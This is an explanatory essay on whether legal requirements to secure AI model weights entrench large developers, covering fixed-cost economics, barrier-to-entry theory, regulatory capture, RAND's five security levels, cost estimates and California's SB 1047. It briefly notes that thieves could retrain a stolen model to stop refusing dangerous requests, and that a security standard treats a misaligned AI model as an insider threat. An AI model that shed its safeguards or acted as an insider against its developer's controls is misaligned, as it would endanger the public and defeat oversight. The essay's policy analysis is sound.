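# Do security requirements for AI model weights protect large developers from competition?

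## The claim and the economics behind it

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A large language model has billions of them, stored in files, and anyone who copies those files can run the model on suitable hardware. Since 2024, legislators in the United States and the European Union have proposed or passed several laws requiring developers of the most capable models to protect their weights against theft, or at least disclose how they protect them. Critics object that these requirements also protect the largest developers from competition. They argue that a laboratory with tens of billions of dollars in revenue can easily afford heavy security, while a start-up or a university group cannot. They often call the result a regulatory moat.

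### What a weight-security requirement demands

Training a frontier model requires enormous spending on chips, electricity and researchers, but copying the finished weights costs almost nothing, so they are attractive to rival companies and foreign intelligence services. Once the weights run on a thief's own machines, the developer can no longer watch for misuse or cut off a user, and the thief can train the model further to stop it from refusing dangerous requests.

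Developers already have a commercial reason to prevent the theft of their model weights. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, argue that this reason may be too weak. They compared security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed people from government, AI companies and the cybersecurity field. If a hostile state misused a stolen model, most of the damage would fall on the public, so a developer that counts only its own losses will spend too little on prevention. Laboratories racing one another may also think security slows them down, particularly if each suspects the others of skimping on it.

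The law can require developers to improve their security in several ways, which differ greatly in cost. The most expensive is to require controls such as limits on who can read the weights, encryption, restrictions on what can leave the network, staff vetting, and guards on the building. How strict these controls are depends on which attackers the legislator wants to stop, and RAND's five security levels range from amateurs to the most capable states. The law can also require developers to demonstrate their security, for example by admitting auditors, reporting incidents, or letting government specialists try to break in. The lightest requirement is disclosure, under which a developer publishes a description of its security and must then adhere to it.

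Outcome-based security rules can be harder for small firms to follow than prescriptive ones, even though they are more flexible. A prescriptive rule specifies the measure, such as which kind of login to use or how often to scan the network, while an outcome-based rule sets only the goal and leaves the means to the firm. The firm then has to assess its own risks, write a security plan and defend it to a reviewer. Mitch and colleagues note that small American health care providers struggled with this under the federal health privacy law because they lacked the expertise in-house.

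### Who makes the claim

Mitch and colleagues themselves warn that "overly stringent security standards may favor well-resourced companies" and keep smaller ones out of the market. Their version of the concern about competition is the most directly relevant to weight security. Most other critics discuss AI regulation in general and treat security as one cost among several.

The venture capital firm a16z argues in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that the costs of state AI laws fall hardest on start-ups, which it calls "Little Tech", while larger firms absorb them. a16z invests in start-ups, so it has a stake in the answer. In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya summarises others' accusation that the AI company Anthropic is pursuing "regulatory capture dressed as national security", with compliance costs that only large laboratories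 can carry. In September 2026, Joe Lonsdale, who runs a venture capital firm and holds a stake in Anthropic, made the related complaint that people close to Anthropic and at OpenAI fund advocacy groups whose work could help a few leading companies shape the industry's rules (Brock, 2026, *Anthropic investor Lonsdale says AI firms stoking fear to sway policy*).

People on both the left and the right share this suspicion. In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, a column in the conservative *Washington Examiner*, Carney (2026) argues that big business does not need to capture the regulations because it created them. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, published in the left-leaning *New Republic*, Noah (2026) thinks regulation is necessary but does not want it to come from Anthropic and OpenAI.

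In its strongest form, the claim is that security requirements protect large developers from competition even if everyone acts in good faith. Protecting weights against a serious attacker takes a specialist team and purpose-built systems, which cost roughly the same whether a developer has a thousand customers or a hundred million. The largest developers have already paid for most of this to protect their own property. A law requiring it therefore changes little for them but imposes a large cost on other developers when they have the least money. Some potential competitors then give up or never start, so the incumbents face less competition than they otherwise might have.

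### The arithmetic of a fixed cost

A fixed cost stays the same whatever a firm's size or output, and a variable cost grows with them. Security spending includes both. A team that hunts for intruders around the clock and the design of a locked-down training cluster are mostly fixed costs. Background checks on employees and protective hardware for each rack of chips are mostly variable. If a rule imposes a fixed cost F and a variable cost equal to a fraction v of revenue, its total cost as a share of revenue R is F/R + v. F/R halves each time revenue doubles, while v is the same for every firm.

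Suppose, purely for illustration, that F is $50 million a year and v is zero.

| Illustrative developer | Annual revenue (R) | Share taken by the rule (F/R) |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | $50 billion | 0.1% |
| Mid-sized developer | $500 million | 10% |
| Start-up | $25 million | 200% |

The critics' case rests on the difference between the top and bottom rows. R Street, a free-market think tank, makes the same calculation with smaller sums in *Regulations Can Create the Monopolies They're Meant to Prevent*, where a $2 million compliance burden is 0.2 percent of revenue for a billion-dollar company and 20 percent for a $10 million one. It adds that the form of a rule affects the size of F. A law that dictates particular monitoring systems and compliance staff creates fixed costs, whereas a law that makes firms liable for harm lets them find the cheapest way to avoid it.

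*Why Compliance Costs of AI Commercialization May Be Holding Start-Ups Back*, in the Kennedy School Review, simulates a start-up whose fixed compliance cost rises by 200 percent. Its operating margin drops from 13 percent to minus 7 percent, while a technology giant's barely changes. A 20-point drop from a 200 percent rise means that the start-up was already spending 10 percent of its revenue on fixed compliance, and the size of the drop depends on that assumption. The article draws on the experience of PerceptIn, a self-driving vehicle company, which spent an average of $344,000 on compliance for each deployment project, compared with about $150,000 on research and development. These compliance costs recur with every new project, which makes them partly variable, and none of them has to do with protecting weights.

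Comparing the number of firms before and after a law is not a much more reliable way to measure its effect. R Street notes that the number of American community banks fell from 6,802 in 2012 to 4,750 in 2019, after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 tightened financial regulation. But the number of banks in the United States had been falling since the 1980s, so some of the decline would have happened anyway.

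Comparing the cost with revenue makes sense for a business funded by sales, but an AI entrant is funded mostly by investors. Suppose the start-up in the bottom row needs $1 billion a year for computing and staff to approach the frontier. It has to raise nearly all of that whatever the law requires, and the same $50 million, which is twice its revenue, adds 5 percent to the total. Both figures are correct, but the comparison with revenue describes the firm's current accounts, while an investor would care more about how much the rule adds to the cost of the attempt, which the 5 percent figure comes closer to measuring.

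An extra 5 percent on the outlay can still deter some ventures. If investors expect a venture to return $1.20 for each dollar they put in, the extra 5 percent lowers that to about $1.14, and they still fund it. If they expected $1.03, the return falls to about 98 cents, and they do not. The rule deters ventures that were barely worth funding, and how many of those exist is an empirical question. For a university group with $5 million a year, F is ten times the entire budget, so all that matters is whether the rule applies to the group.

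### A market that was already concentrated

The billion-dollar figure above is a placeholder, but entry at the frontier is expensive for reasons unrelated to security law. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, analysed the market for large general-purpose models in its early commercial phase and found a strong tendency towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can serve the market at lower cost than several. Training a model is expensive but serving one more user costs little, so average cost keeps falling as a developer grows. Computing power, skilled researchers and data are also scarce. First movers have an advantage, though they have to keep spending on products and distribution to hold it. At the time, a handful of companies, all linked to the big technology firms, were building the most advanced models. Behind the frontier, however,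 Vipra and Korinek saw intense competition and many open-source models.

A security rule aimed at the frontier would therefore apply to a market that few firms could enter anyway. The legal research group LawAI, commenting on a draft California report on frontier models, suggested that lawmakers need worry less about hampering innovation where a few large actors receive large, stable investments than where many small start-ups are experimenting. A critic would answer that having so few actors is the problem, and that losing a sixth serious competitor does more harm in a market with only four or five than in one with many. Both arguments have some force, and both imply that the rule should be judged against the market that would exist without it, which would already be concentrated.

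### Two meanings of "barrier to entry"

People who disagree about whether a rule is a barrier to entry sometimes mean different things by the term. McAfee and Mialon (2004), in *Barriers to Entry in Antitrust Analysis*, trace the confusion to a disagreement between two economists, Joe Bain and George Stigler. In 1956, Bain defined a barrier as any advantage that lets established sellers persistently keep their prices above the competitive level without drawing in new firms. In 1968, Stigler defined it as a cost that firms seeking to enter an industry must bear but firms already in it do not. Large capital needs and economies of scale are barriers under Bain's definition but not under Stigler's, provided that entrants can use the same technology as established firms. American courts have used both definitions.

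If a rule required every developer, old or new, to spend $50 million a year on security, an entrant expecting $500 million in sales would have to charge about 10 percent more to cover it. An incumbent with $50 billion in sales would have to charge only 0.1 percent more. If their costs were otherwise alike, the incumbent could raise its price by nearly 10 percent before entry became worthwhile, and keep almost all of the increase as profit. The rule is a barrier by Bain's definition but not by Stigler's, since both firms pay the same $50 million.

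McAfee and Mialon would object to the first half of that argument. Economies of scale keep an entrant out only if customers are slow to switch; otherwise, the entrant can expect to grow and spread the cost as the incumbent does. They call scale an "ancillary" barrier, which has little effect alone but reinforces other barriers. The second half also has a weakness, because today's incumbents built their businesses before weight-security laws existed. They pay the $50 million now, when they can easily afford it, and never had to pay it when they were the size of a start-up. McAfee and Mialon's restatement of Stigler includes costs that incumbents "have not had to incur", and the cost of a rule introduced late in an industry's life comes close to fitting that description.

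Carlton (2005), in *Barriers to Entry*, doubts that the term "barrier to entry" is worth keeping. Carlton borrows an example from Stigler in which a government allows only 100 firms into an industry and sells the licences on an open market. Entry is restricted, but all firms face the same licence price, so no barrier exists under Stigler's definition. Carlton thinks this badly distorts the ordinary meaning of the words, and finds it more useful to ask how quickly new firms would enter and reduce high profits. That depends partly on whether costs are merely fixed or also sunk, meaning that a firm cannot recover them if it closes. A developer can stop paying a security team, but it cannot recover much of what it spends on fitting out a hardened data centre. McAfee and Mialon add that large sunk costs combined with uncertainty give firms a reason to wait. In AI, the law itself may create that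 uncertainty, since a start-up that does not know which security standard will bind it in two years has a reason to delay building to any of them. AI moves so fast that a two-year delay may have much the same effect as exclusion.

### Capture, and how a firm can gain from a costly rule

Many critics go further and hold that incumbents want these rules. The classic source is *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), in which Stigler argues that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. The state can do things for an industry that no firm can do for itself, above all keep newcomers out. Stigler explains that this is often worth more than cash, because a subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it. One of his examples is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. This is the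 theory of regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used that phrase in the article.

A duty to guard weights is a much less direct way to keep out competitors than an airline certificate, because any firm that meets the standard may compete. The AI licensing scheme that OpenAI's leadership advocated before Congress in 2023 would have been closer to Stigler's model. Stigler also described a limit on capture that critics of AI laws seldom mention. Small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, and they use it. When the United States rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, while the largest received only 3.8 percent. An AI law that exempts small developers would fit that pattern. An anniversary essay in ProMarket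 lists overclaiming first among the faults of Stigler's article.

Stigler's theory explains why an industry might seek regulation but says less about why one firm would welcome a rule that costs it money. Salop and Scheffman (1983) explained this in *Raising Rivals' Costs*. In their model, one large firm sets the price and a fringe of small firms follows it. When everyone's costs rise, the small firms produce less, the market price rises, and the large firm sells its usual quantity at the new price. Its profit increases if the price rises by more than its own average cost does. Unlike selling at a loss to ruin competitors, this strategy is profitable at once, does not require large financial reserves, and works even if every rival survives.

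In their model the large firm is sure to gain when

c / m < 1 / (1 + e / ((1 − s) × r))

where c is the rise in the large firm's average cost, m is the rise in what it costs the small firms to produce one more unit, s is the large firm's market share, and e and r measure how strongly customers and small firms respond to price. With a share of 60 percent and both responses equal to 1, the right-hand side is about 0.29: the large firm profits if its own costs rise by less than 29 percent of the increase its rivals suffer. If customers are less sensitive to price, with e at 0.25, the figure goes up to about 62 percent. As s approaches 100 percent it falls towards zero, since a firm with almost no rivals has little to gain from hurting them.

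Salop and Scheffman give government regulation and product standards as examples, and observe that a compulsory standard can shut out rivals while being "virtually costless to the predator". This describes an incumbent that already meets the standard. Their model is harder to apply to weight security, because its condition depends on m, the cost of one more unit, and a purely fixed cost leaves m at zero. A start-up that has paid for its security team charges its next customer no more than before. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, note that the traditional literature concentrated on variable costs, and they study fixed ones. With a fixed cost, the incumbent gains a price advantage only if the cost is large enough to make some competitor leave the market or decide not to enter it, so the moat that critics describe is closer to all-or-nothing than the phrase "raising rivals'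 costs" suggests.

### Motive and effect

None of this establishes what any AI company intends, and intentions matter less for judging a rule than the debate over them might suggest. R Street, which is firmly on the critics' side, regards incumbents' support for regulation as "rational business strategy rather than conspiracy" and allows that they can sincerely care about safety while protecting their position. An incumbent's enthusiasm for a rule is some evidence that it does not expect the rule to hurt it, but poor evidence that the rule does no good. If theft of weights endangers outsiders in the way that Mitch and colleagues describe, a rule to prevent it may be worth having even if the companies that lobbied for it wanted to protect their market share.

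A regulation can also favor established firms when nobody intended it to. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), a post on the Conversable Economist blog, describes an example from the economist Sam Peltzman: American drug regulators require proof that new medicines are safe and effective, and established firms can bear the expense of that proof far more easily than small innovators can. Few people would abolish the requirement for that reason. A legislator with no ties to any AI lab could write a weight-security law that had the same effect. Even if such a law entrenched incumbents, the security could be worth the loss of competition, but judging that requires knowing how large the loss is.

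### Four questions to ask of any rule

The size of the loss depends on four things.

1. Does the rule cover the entrant? Many AI laws apply only above a compute threshold, an amount of training computation measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or above a revenue threshold. A start-up below the line pays nothing, though it may hesitate to cross it. Coverage also decides what happens to developers who publish their weights for anyone to download. A strict duty of secrecy would forbid them to do so, and that is a separate complaint from the one about cost.

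2. Is the cost additional? Only spending that a developer would not have undertaken anyway counts against the rule. CSIS, in *Toward a Federal Framework*, finds that the AI bills which became law in American states are the modest ones that mirror industry practice. For incumbents, then, the additional cost may be close to nothing. Entrants need a separate answer. If investors and business customers would insist on the same security, the law adds little for them either; if they would not, the entrant alone faces a new bill, and the asymmetry is at its worst.

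3. Is it fixed? A cost that grows in step with the developer takes the same share from everyone and gives size no advantage. The more of the bill that goes on teams, audits and system design, the better the critics' case. Outside suppliers can change the answer, because a start-up that rents protected computing by the hour turns part of a fixed cost into a variable one.

4. Is it large beside the other costs of entry? A rule can cover entrants, add to their costs and consist entirely of fixed charges, and still make no difference to who competes, if computing and salaries cost twenty times as much.

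The strong form of the claim holds only if the answer to all four questions is yes. The last question is the hardest to answer in the abstract, because the $50 million used here is an invented figure, and the same reasoning would lead to a different conclusion at $5 million or $500 million.

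## What it costs to protect model weights

Good passwords and encryption will keep a casual hacker away from model weights, but stopping a foreign intelligence service may take a purpose-built data centre. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) divides this range into five security levels, SL1 to SL5. RAND interviewed 32 experts for the paper, including 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security.

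RAND offers the levels for information and says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so they are not binding on their own. However, *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) suggests that governments could tie market access, or permission to deploy a model, to reaching a given level.

### Five levels, each defined by an attacker

RAND sorted hacking operations into five categories by the people, time and money behind them. It then listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights, in nine groups. They range from exploiting unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, tampered hardware and armed break-ins. Attackers have used the great majority of them.

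Experts then estimated how likely each category of attacker would be to succeed with each attack vector against an ordinary technology company, on a scale from 1 (up to 20 percent) to 5 (more than 80 percent). Training an agent to get hired by the company, for example, scores 1 for a crime syndicate, 3 for a routine state operation and 5 for a leading state's top-priority operation. Each security level contains the measures RAND thought necessary against everything the matching category of attacker could plausibly do.

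| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's resources | Characteristic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs, standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making an opportunistic attempt | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; hardware login keys; break-in tests by an outside firm; a response team on call day and night |
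| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled staff | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider's access | Software interfaces that make copying hard; two-person approval of sensitive code; staff vetting; elite hired attackers |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Weights on physically separate machines; hardware limits on outgoing data; encryption of weights while in use; no phones nearby |
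| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network; armed guards; mathematically verified hardware; eight independent layers of defence |

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. A developer cannot make up for a gap in one area by spending more in another, since excellent software security does not protect against a bribed engineer. A start-up therefore has to close most of the same gaps as an incumbent, which is the main reason to expect a large fixed cost.

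One measure limits how much data can leave the server that holds the weights. A large model can take up a terabyte or more, while a researcher working with it often needs only text and a few numbers back. RAND gives the example of a server that can send out no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, copying a terabyte would take about 285 years. Theft could take less time than that, because a compressed copy or part of the model could be enough, and RAND advises setting the limit with that in mind. The experts disagreed about this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and easy to work with, while others thought it ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

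The experts disagreed even more about the top of the scale. Almost everyone accepted the lists for SL1 and SL2. Opinions on SL4 and SL5 ranged from the view that SL3 measures would already stop every attacker to the view that nothing would seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation. Any price for "security against states" is therefore uncertain, and better accounting would not fix this, because the experts do not agree on what the developer should buy.

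### Time, money and government help

RAND says that cost and effort "rise significantly" from one security level to the next, but it gives no price for any of them. It says SL4 requires considerably greater sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the levels below. In 2024 it judged SL5 impossible to achieve, partly because some of the necessary equipment did not exist, and it expected that developers would need help from the national security community to reach it.

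Gekker and colleagues think AI laboratories can reach SL3 in about one year and SL4 in two to three years with private money, while SL5 would take at least five years and require active government support. They give no prices, but they say each additional layer of protection costs much more than the last. Several of them work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI laboratories, and they disclose that the company could profit if others followed their recommendations.

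The SL5 Task Force is more optimistic about the timing. It wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the first draft of the group's standard, concentrates on measures that developers must plan years ahead. A company's most sensitive work would run on a network with no connection to the outside world. The weights would be kept on that network in "weight enclaves", each within a single building, where only tested and signed code could run. The buildings would follow the construction rules for rooms in which the US government handles secret intelligence, with interlocking double doors and shielding against radio emissions. No one could enter the most sensitive areas alone.

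The draft also calls for AI chips that protect the weights even if an attacker controls the computer around them. Current commercial chips do not fully meet that requirement, and a developer that wants the missing features has to request them before chip makers finish a design. An incumbent that buys hundreds of thousands of chips can expect chip makers to consider its request, but a start-up probably cannot.

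Large developers also contributed to the draft. It thanks OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, among others, though it notes that a mention does not imply endorsement. It is sensible to consult the people who protect the most valuable weights, but if a legislature later copied the standard into law, the largest developers would have helped shape a rule that they could meet more easily than anyone else.

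The only prominent dollar figure comes from *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* by Nevo, who was also first author of the RAND study. Nevo proposes a national programme to make SL5 possible, starting with small prototypes that could run finished models but not train new ones. Full-scale SL5 facilities would then need "tens of billions in funding". Nevo does not explain how the figure was reached. It seems to cover the construction of entire data centres, not just the added cost of security, and a developer would have to pay for much of that construction anyway.

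The government would own these facilities and run them with private partners, as the US Department of Energy does with its national laboratories. Developers would avoid much of the fixed cost, but competition would depend on which of them the government admitted. An entrant without a place could be worse off than under an expensive rule it had some chance of meeting.

### How much of this would be new spending

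The leading laboratories already have some of these measures in place. In *Security*, a conference talk from May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that a few of the most advanced might have adopted some SL4 measures, and that some were much further behind. This was one specialist's impression, since laboratories do not publish their security levels, and it is now a year and a half old.

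Later evidence is less specific. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found that security varied across the industry and might not withstand sophisticated attackers. It reported no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, although RAND had earlier counted at least one leak of a leading model. Anthropic's "ASL-3" security standard, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), covers attacks by criminal hackers, corporate spies, the company's own employees and state programmes that use untargeted techniques. This list is close to RAND's description of an SL3 attacker.

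A law requiring SL3 would therefore probably add little to what the leading laboratories already spend. For an entrant starting from SL1, nearly the whole cost would be new, unless its investors or customers insisted on SL3 anyway. Nobody has built SL5, so a law requiring it would impose new costs on incumbents as well as entrants.

### Which costs grow with the developer

The security team is the clearest fixed cost. Keeping a single post staffed around the clock takes more than four people working 40-hour weeks, however few customers the company has. The costs of designing the interfaces to the weights and hiring elite outsiders to attack them are also largely fixed. At SL4, RAND calls for each interface to run on specialised hardware that cannot execute arbitrary code. At SL5, it calls for a team dedicated to finding unknown vulnerabilities, and a tamper-proof device that can run or adjust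 a model but cannot output its weights. RAND knew of no such device. Whoever designs the first one will pay for years of research, and that cost will not depend on the company's size.

Other costs rise with the number of employees. SL3 includes background checks for everyone and extensive screening every six months for people with access to the weights. The SL5 draft sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity, with disclosure forms modelled on those for US security clearances and, for the most sensitive jobs, interviews with references. Lost working time may be the larger expense. Under SL3, a security specialist has to review sensitive actions before they happen. Under SL4, changes to the code that handles the weights must wait for a set period, such as 24 hours. If such procedures took two hours out of everyone's 40-hour week, a company of 5,000 would lose the equivalent of 250 full-time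 workers.

A law that also covered a developer's research secrets would raise this part of the cost. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) studied how to protect the techniques behind AI models, which exist in conversations, documents and people's heads as well as in code. They found that the lowest two of five levels of protection impose a minimal burden and that a developer could probably reach the third without changing beyond recognition. The top two would restrict researchers' travel and communication and divide them into groups with limited access to each other's work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these restrictions to hurt productivity more than protecting weights does, because weights can stay on a few servers.

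The cost of physical protection rises with each data centre. SL3 calls for at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints on every route to the machines, with frequent sweeps for intruders. SL5 adds armed guards and regular inspections of every device for drill holes, bugs and replaced cables. Spending on shielded racks and better-protected chips would rise with the amount of computing. The nuclear industry offers a rough comparison. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites an estimate that quality requirements for nuclear plants add 23 percent to the cost of concrete and 41 percent to the cost of steel. A builder pays that premium on every tonne, so large builders get no advantage from their size.

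Data centres have a minimum size, though, so part of the cost is still fixed. This hardly matters at SL2, because a developer that keeps its weights with an ordinary cloud provider already meets RAND's requirement for a guarded building. At SL3, other customers can't use the machines that hold the weights, and RAND doubts that a standard cloud service could reach SL4. A start-up that needs a quarter of a building might then have to secure all of it, unless someone rents out protected computing in smaller portions.

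### A rough estimate for two developers

No published estimate for SL3, SL4 or SL5 appears to include both a price and a method, but RAND gives minimum sizes for the security team, which allow a rough calculation. At SL3, the team should have at least two dozen people or 5 percent of the organisation's headcount, whichever is larger. At SL4, it should have about 100 people or more.

The following table applies those minimums to a developer with 50 employees and one with 5,000. It assumes each security specialist costs $400,000 a year including overheads, a round number chosen for illustration. Halving that number would halve every dollar figure but leave the comparison between the two developers unchanged.

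| Security team | 50-person developer | 5,000-person developer |
|---|---|---|
| SL3: people | 24 | 250 |
| SL3: compared with total staff | 48% | 5% |
| SL3: assumed annual cost | $9.6 million | $100 million |
| SL4: people | 100 | 250 |
| SL4: compared with total staff | 200% | 5% |
| SL4: assumed annual cost | $40 million | $100 million |

The large developer's figure stays the same at SL4 because 5 percent of its staff is already more than 100 people, although it would need more experienced people. RAND wants at least ten members of an SL4 team to have hands-on experience of capable states' hacking operations, in both attack and defence. Few people have that experience, so the small developer may have to pay them well above the assumed rate.

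Under RAND's rule, growth stops reducing the share of staff needed for security once a company reaches 480 employees at SL3, or 2,000 at SL4. An SL3 team needs at least two dozen people, which is 5 percent of 480 employees and a larger share of any smaller company. Above 480, the share stays at 5 percent. If these minimums are roughly right, an SL3 requirement puts very small developers at a staffing disadvantage but gives a company of 5,000 no staffing advantage over a challenger of 500.

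The effect of these costs on a developer depends on what it is trying to build. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), training programmes for the 2026 frontier cost hundreds of millions of dollars each. Suppose the 50-person developer attempts one that costs $500 million. The SL3 team adds about 2 percent to its outlay in the first year, and the SL4 team adds 8 percent. An investor who expected to get back $1.03 for every dollar would get back about $1.01 with the SL3 team, but only about 95 cents with the SL4 team.

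These percentages should fall if training keeps getting more expensive and the necessary team does not grow. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports projections that training a frontier model will cost $1 billion to $3 billion in late 2027. At $2 billion, the SL4 team would add 2 percent to that cost. Weight security would then be a smaller obstacle to entry, relative to the others, than it is now, mainly because the others would have grown so much.

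Protective hardware could easily cost more than the SL3 team. Chips make up roughly half to two-thirds of the cost of developing a frontier model, so if protective features raised their price by 10 percent (again an invented figure), the whole project would cost 5 to 7 percent more, for the incumbent as well. On a $500 million programme, that would be between $25 million and $33 million.

The estimate leaves out buildings, paying people to test the defenses by attacking them, and lost working time, for which no comparable benchmarks exist. It also counts the entire team as new spending, although any serious developer would employ some security staff even if no law required it. The previous section's illustrative figure of $50 million still looks plausible for a small developer at SL4, but it looks too high for one at SL3 unless the omitted items are large.

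A university group with $5 million a year still could not afford SL3, because the team alone would cost nearly twice its budget. RAND intended its levels for frontier models whose weights someone judges critical to secure, not for groups like this. It also sees no value in guarding copies of a model that the developer has already published. A law that imposed SL3 on every developer would go far beyond what RAND recommends.

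### When it helps to be small

A small developer also has some advantages. At SL3, RAND would let at most 100 people run their own code on the weights through a connection that limits what they can take out. It would let at most 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 make copies. A company of 50 could meet the first two limits without taking access away from anyone. A company of 5,000 may have to change how hundreds of researchers work, and a foreign intelligence service could bribe or threaten any of them.

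Small developers can also choose secure tools before they have built much else. According to Nevo, a leading laboratory's code can run to billions of lines. RAND notes that many existing workflows, including popular software for finding faults in models, give users full access to the weights and would have to change even at SL3. Popular machine-learning platforms probably could not pass a strict SL4 review, because they rely on so many outside components. Replacing these tools and workflows is slow and risky for a company that serves millions of customers. A new company can avoid some of that work, though it gives up convenient tools at a stage when speed matters most.

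Security requirements also make training harder for large developers with several sites. The SL5 draft requires each weight enclave to be in one building and staff to carry large transfers between enclaves on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make it infeasible to train one model across distant data centres. A developer with a single cluster would not be affected by this restriction.

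Finally, attackers prefer valuable targets. The most capable states can mount only a handful of top-priority operations, and they are unlikely to use one against a start-up whose model is a year behind. A developer loses this protection once it catches up with the frontier, because its weights are then worth as much as anyone else's, and it has had less time to prepare. Obscurity is also little help against routine state operations, since RAND estimates that the leading countries can each run more than 100 of those a year.

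Other parts of security are harder for small organisations in ways that headcount does not show. Two-person approval works badly when only one person understands the code, and dividing secrets among compartments is awkward when everyone does several jobs. SL4 also calls for thorough vetting of investors, which is a much bigger task for a start-up that has to raise nearly everything it spends than for a company that lives on its revenue. Rate limits on outgoing data also protect small models less. At 400 kilobytes an hour, copying out a 10-gigabyte model would take under three years, compared with 285 years for a one-terabyte model.

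Being large seems to help a developer a great deal with its security team and specialised equipment, but to make it harder to control staff access and replace old systems. The advantages of being small are largest at SL3, where a small developer can restrict access quickly. They are less likely to outweigh the disadvantages at SL4 and SL5, where a developer needs rare specialists, its own buildings and influence over chip makers before it can protect any weights.

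### What could bring the fixed cost down

O'Keefe and Frazier, who say they generally stand on opposite sides of the debate over how strictly to regulate AI, both argue that AI systems will increasingly be able to carry out compliance tasks cheaply and on their own. These tasks include testing models, compiling transparency reports, watching for security incidents and notifying regulators. They propose that legislators write "automatability triggers" into AI laws, so that a rule takes effect only once automation has brought the cost of complying below a set level. They think this would ease the worry that regulation favours large firms.

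The savings from automation would depend on the kind of cost. O'Keefe and Frazier distinguish administrative costs, such as paperwork, from the substantive cost of changing a product to meet a standard, and they expect a good deal of expense to remain after automation. In weight security, AI could plausibly review access logs, check code changes and assemble evidence for auditors, which keep a 24-person team busy at a company of 50. AI cannot replace a shielded wall, and staff would still lose time to access rules. Automation would thus reduce the costs that are hardest on small developers but leave much of the rest.

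A trigger that delays requirements until AI can do most of the compliance work is difficult to use for weight security, because by then the most capable models will be extremely attractive to thieves. The SL5 draft is written for this period, since its main intended user is a laboratory close to automating AI research. The buildings and chips that such a laboratory needs take years to prepare, so work that began only at the trigger would start too late. Legislators could instead apply the trigger only to reports, audits and similar duties, and set separate dates for construction and hardware.

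Developers would also have to limit what a compliance system can see. RAND's SL3 bars third-party services from accessing the weights, and Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned or compromised AI model as a kind of insider threat. An entrant could still buy an automated auditor from another company, but would have to restrict it to logs and documents or run it entirely on the entrant's own machines.

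Reusable software could lower the cost of the technical defences. Ordinary testing tries a program on a limited number of inputs, while formal verification produces a computer-checkable mathematical proof that the program meets a written specification on every input the specification covers. Once someone has written the specification and the proof, other developers can use the same program at almost no extra cost. An interface that never releases more than a set amount of data would be a good candidate for verification, because it can be small and every developer needs one. Nevo proposes that DARPA, the US military's research agency, fund verification methods for frontier AI that organisations without their own specialists can use. AI systems are also becoming capable of writing such proofs, which should make them much cheaper.

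A proof covers only what its specification describes, so it will not reveal a bribed administrator or a flaw in a chip that the specification assumes to be sound. Developers would also need to connect the verified parts correctly to the rest of their systems. A new company could build around the verified parts from the beginning, while an older one would have to fit them into its existing code.

Chips with built-in protection could spread in a similar way. Probably only the largest developers can persuade manufacturers to add the features in the SL5 draft. But once those features are standard, a start-up can buy chips that include them without having paid for the negotiations or the design, as long as the manufacturer sells to everyone and has enough chips to meet demand.

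## California's SB 1047 and the first dispute over a regulatory moat

The moat argument first shaped a major AI bill in California. In February 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to secure them, test them and take care to prevent catastrophes. The legislature passed it in late August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, so its effect on competition can't be measured. But the bill specifies which developers it would have covered and what they would have had to do, and many of the companies involved put their objections in writing, so readers can check the critics' claims against the text.

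### Duties and thresholds in the final text

The version of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that the California Legislature passed required a developer to put "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" in place before it started training a model. These had to prevent unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification, and suit the model's risks, including the risk from "advanced persistent threats". The bill defined these threats as adversaries with sophisticated expertise and significant resources who can combine several kinds of attack, such as hacking, physical intrusion and deception.

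The attackers in that definition resemble those for whom RAND designed SL4 and SL5, though a developer could have argued that "reasonable" protections meant something less. The bill set an outcome without naming particular controls, the kind of rule that small American health care providers struggled with. An auditor would have reviewed the developer's choices.

The shutdown duty required developers to be able to promptly stop training and switch off the model and any modified versions they still controlled. From January 2026, the audit duty required them to undergo a yearly independent audit and publish a redacted report. They also had to write and publish a safety and security protocol. They had 72 hours to tell the attorney general about serious incidents, such as a theft of weights that raised the risk of mass casualties or comparable harm.

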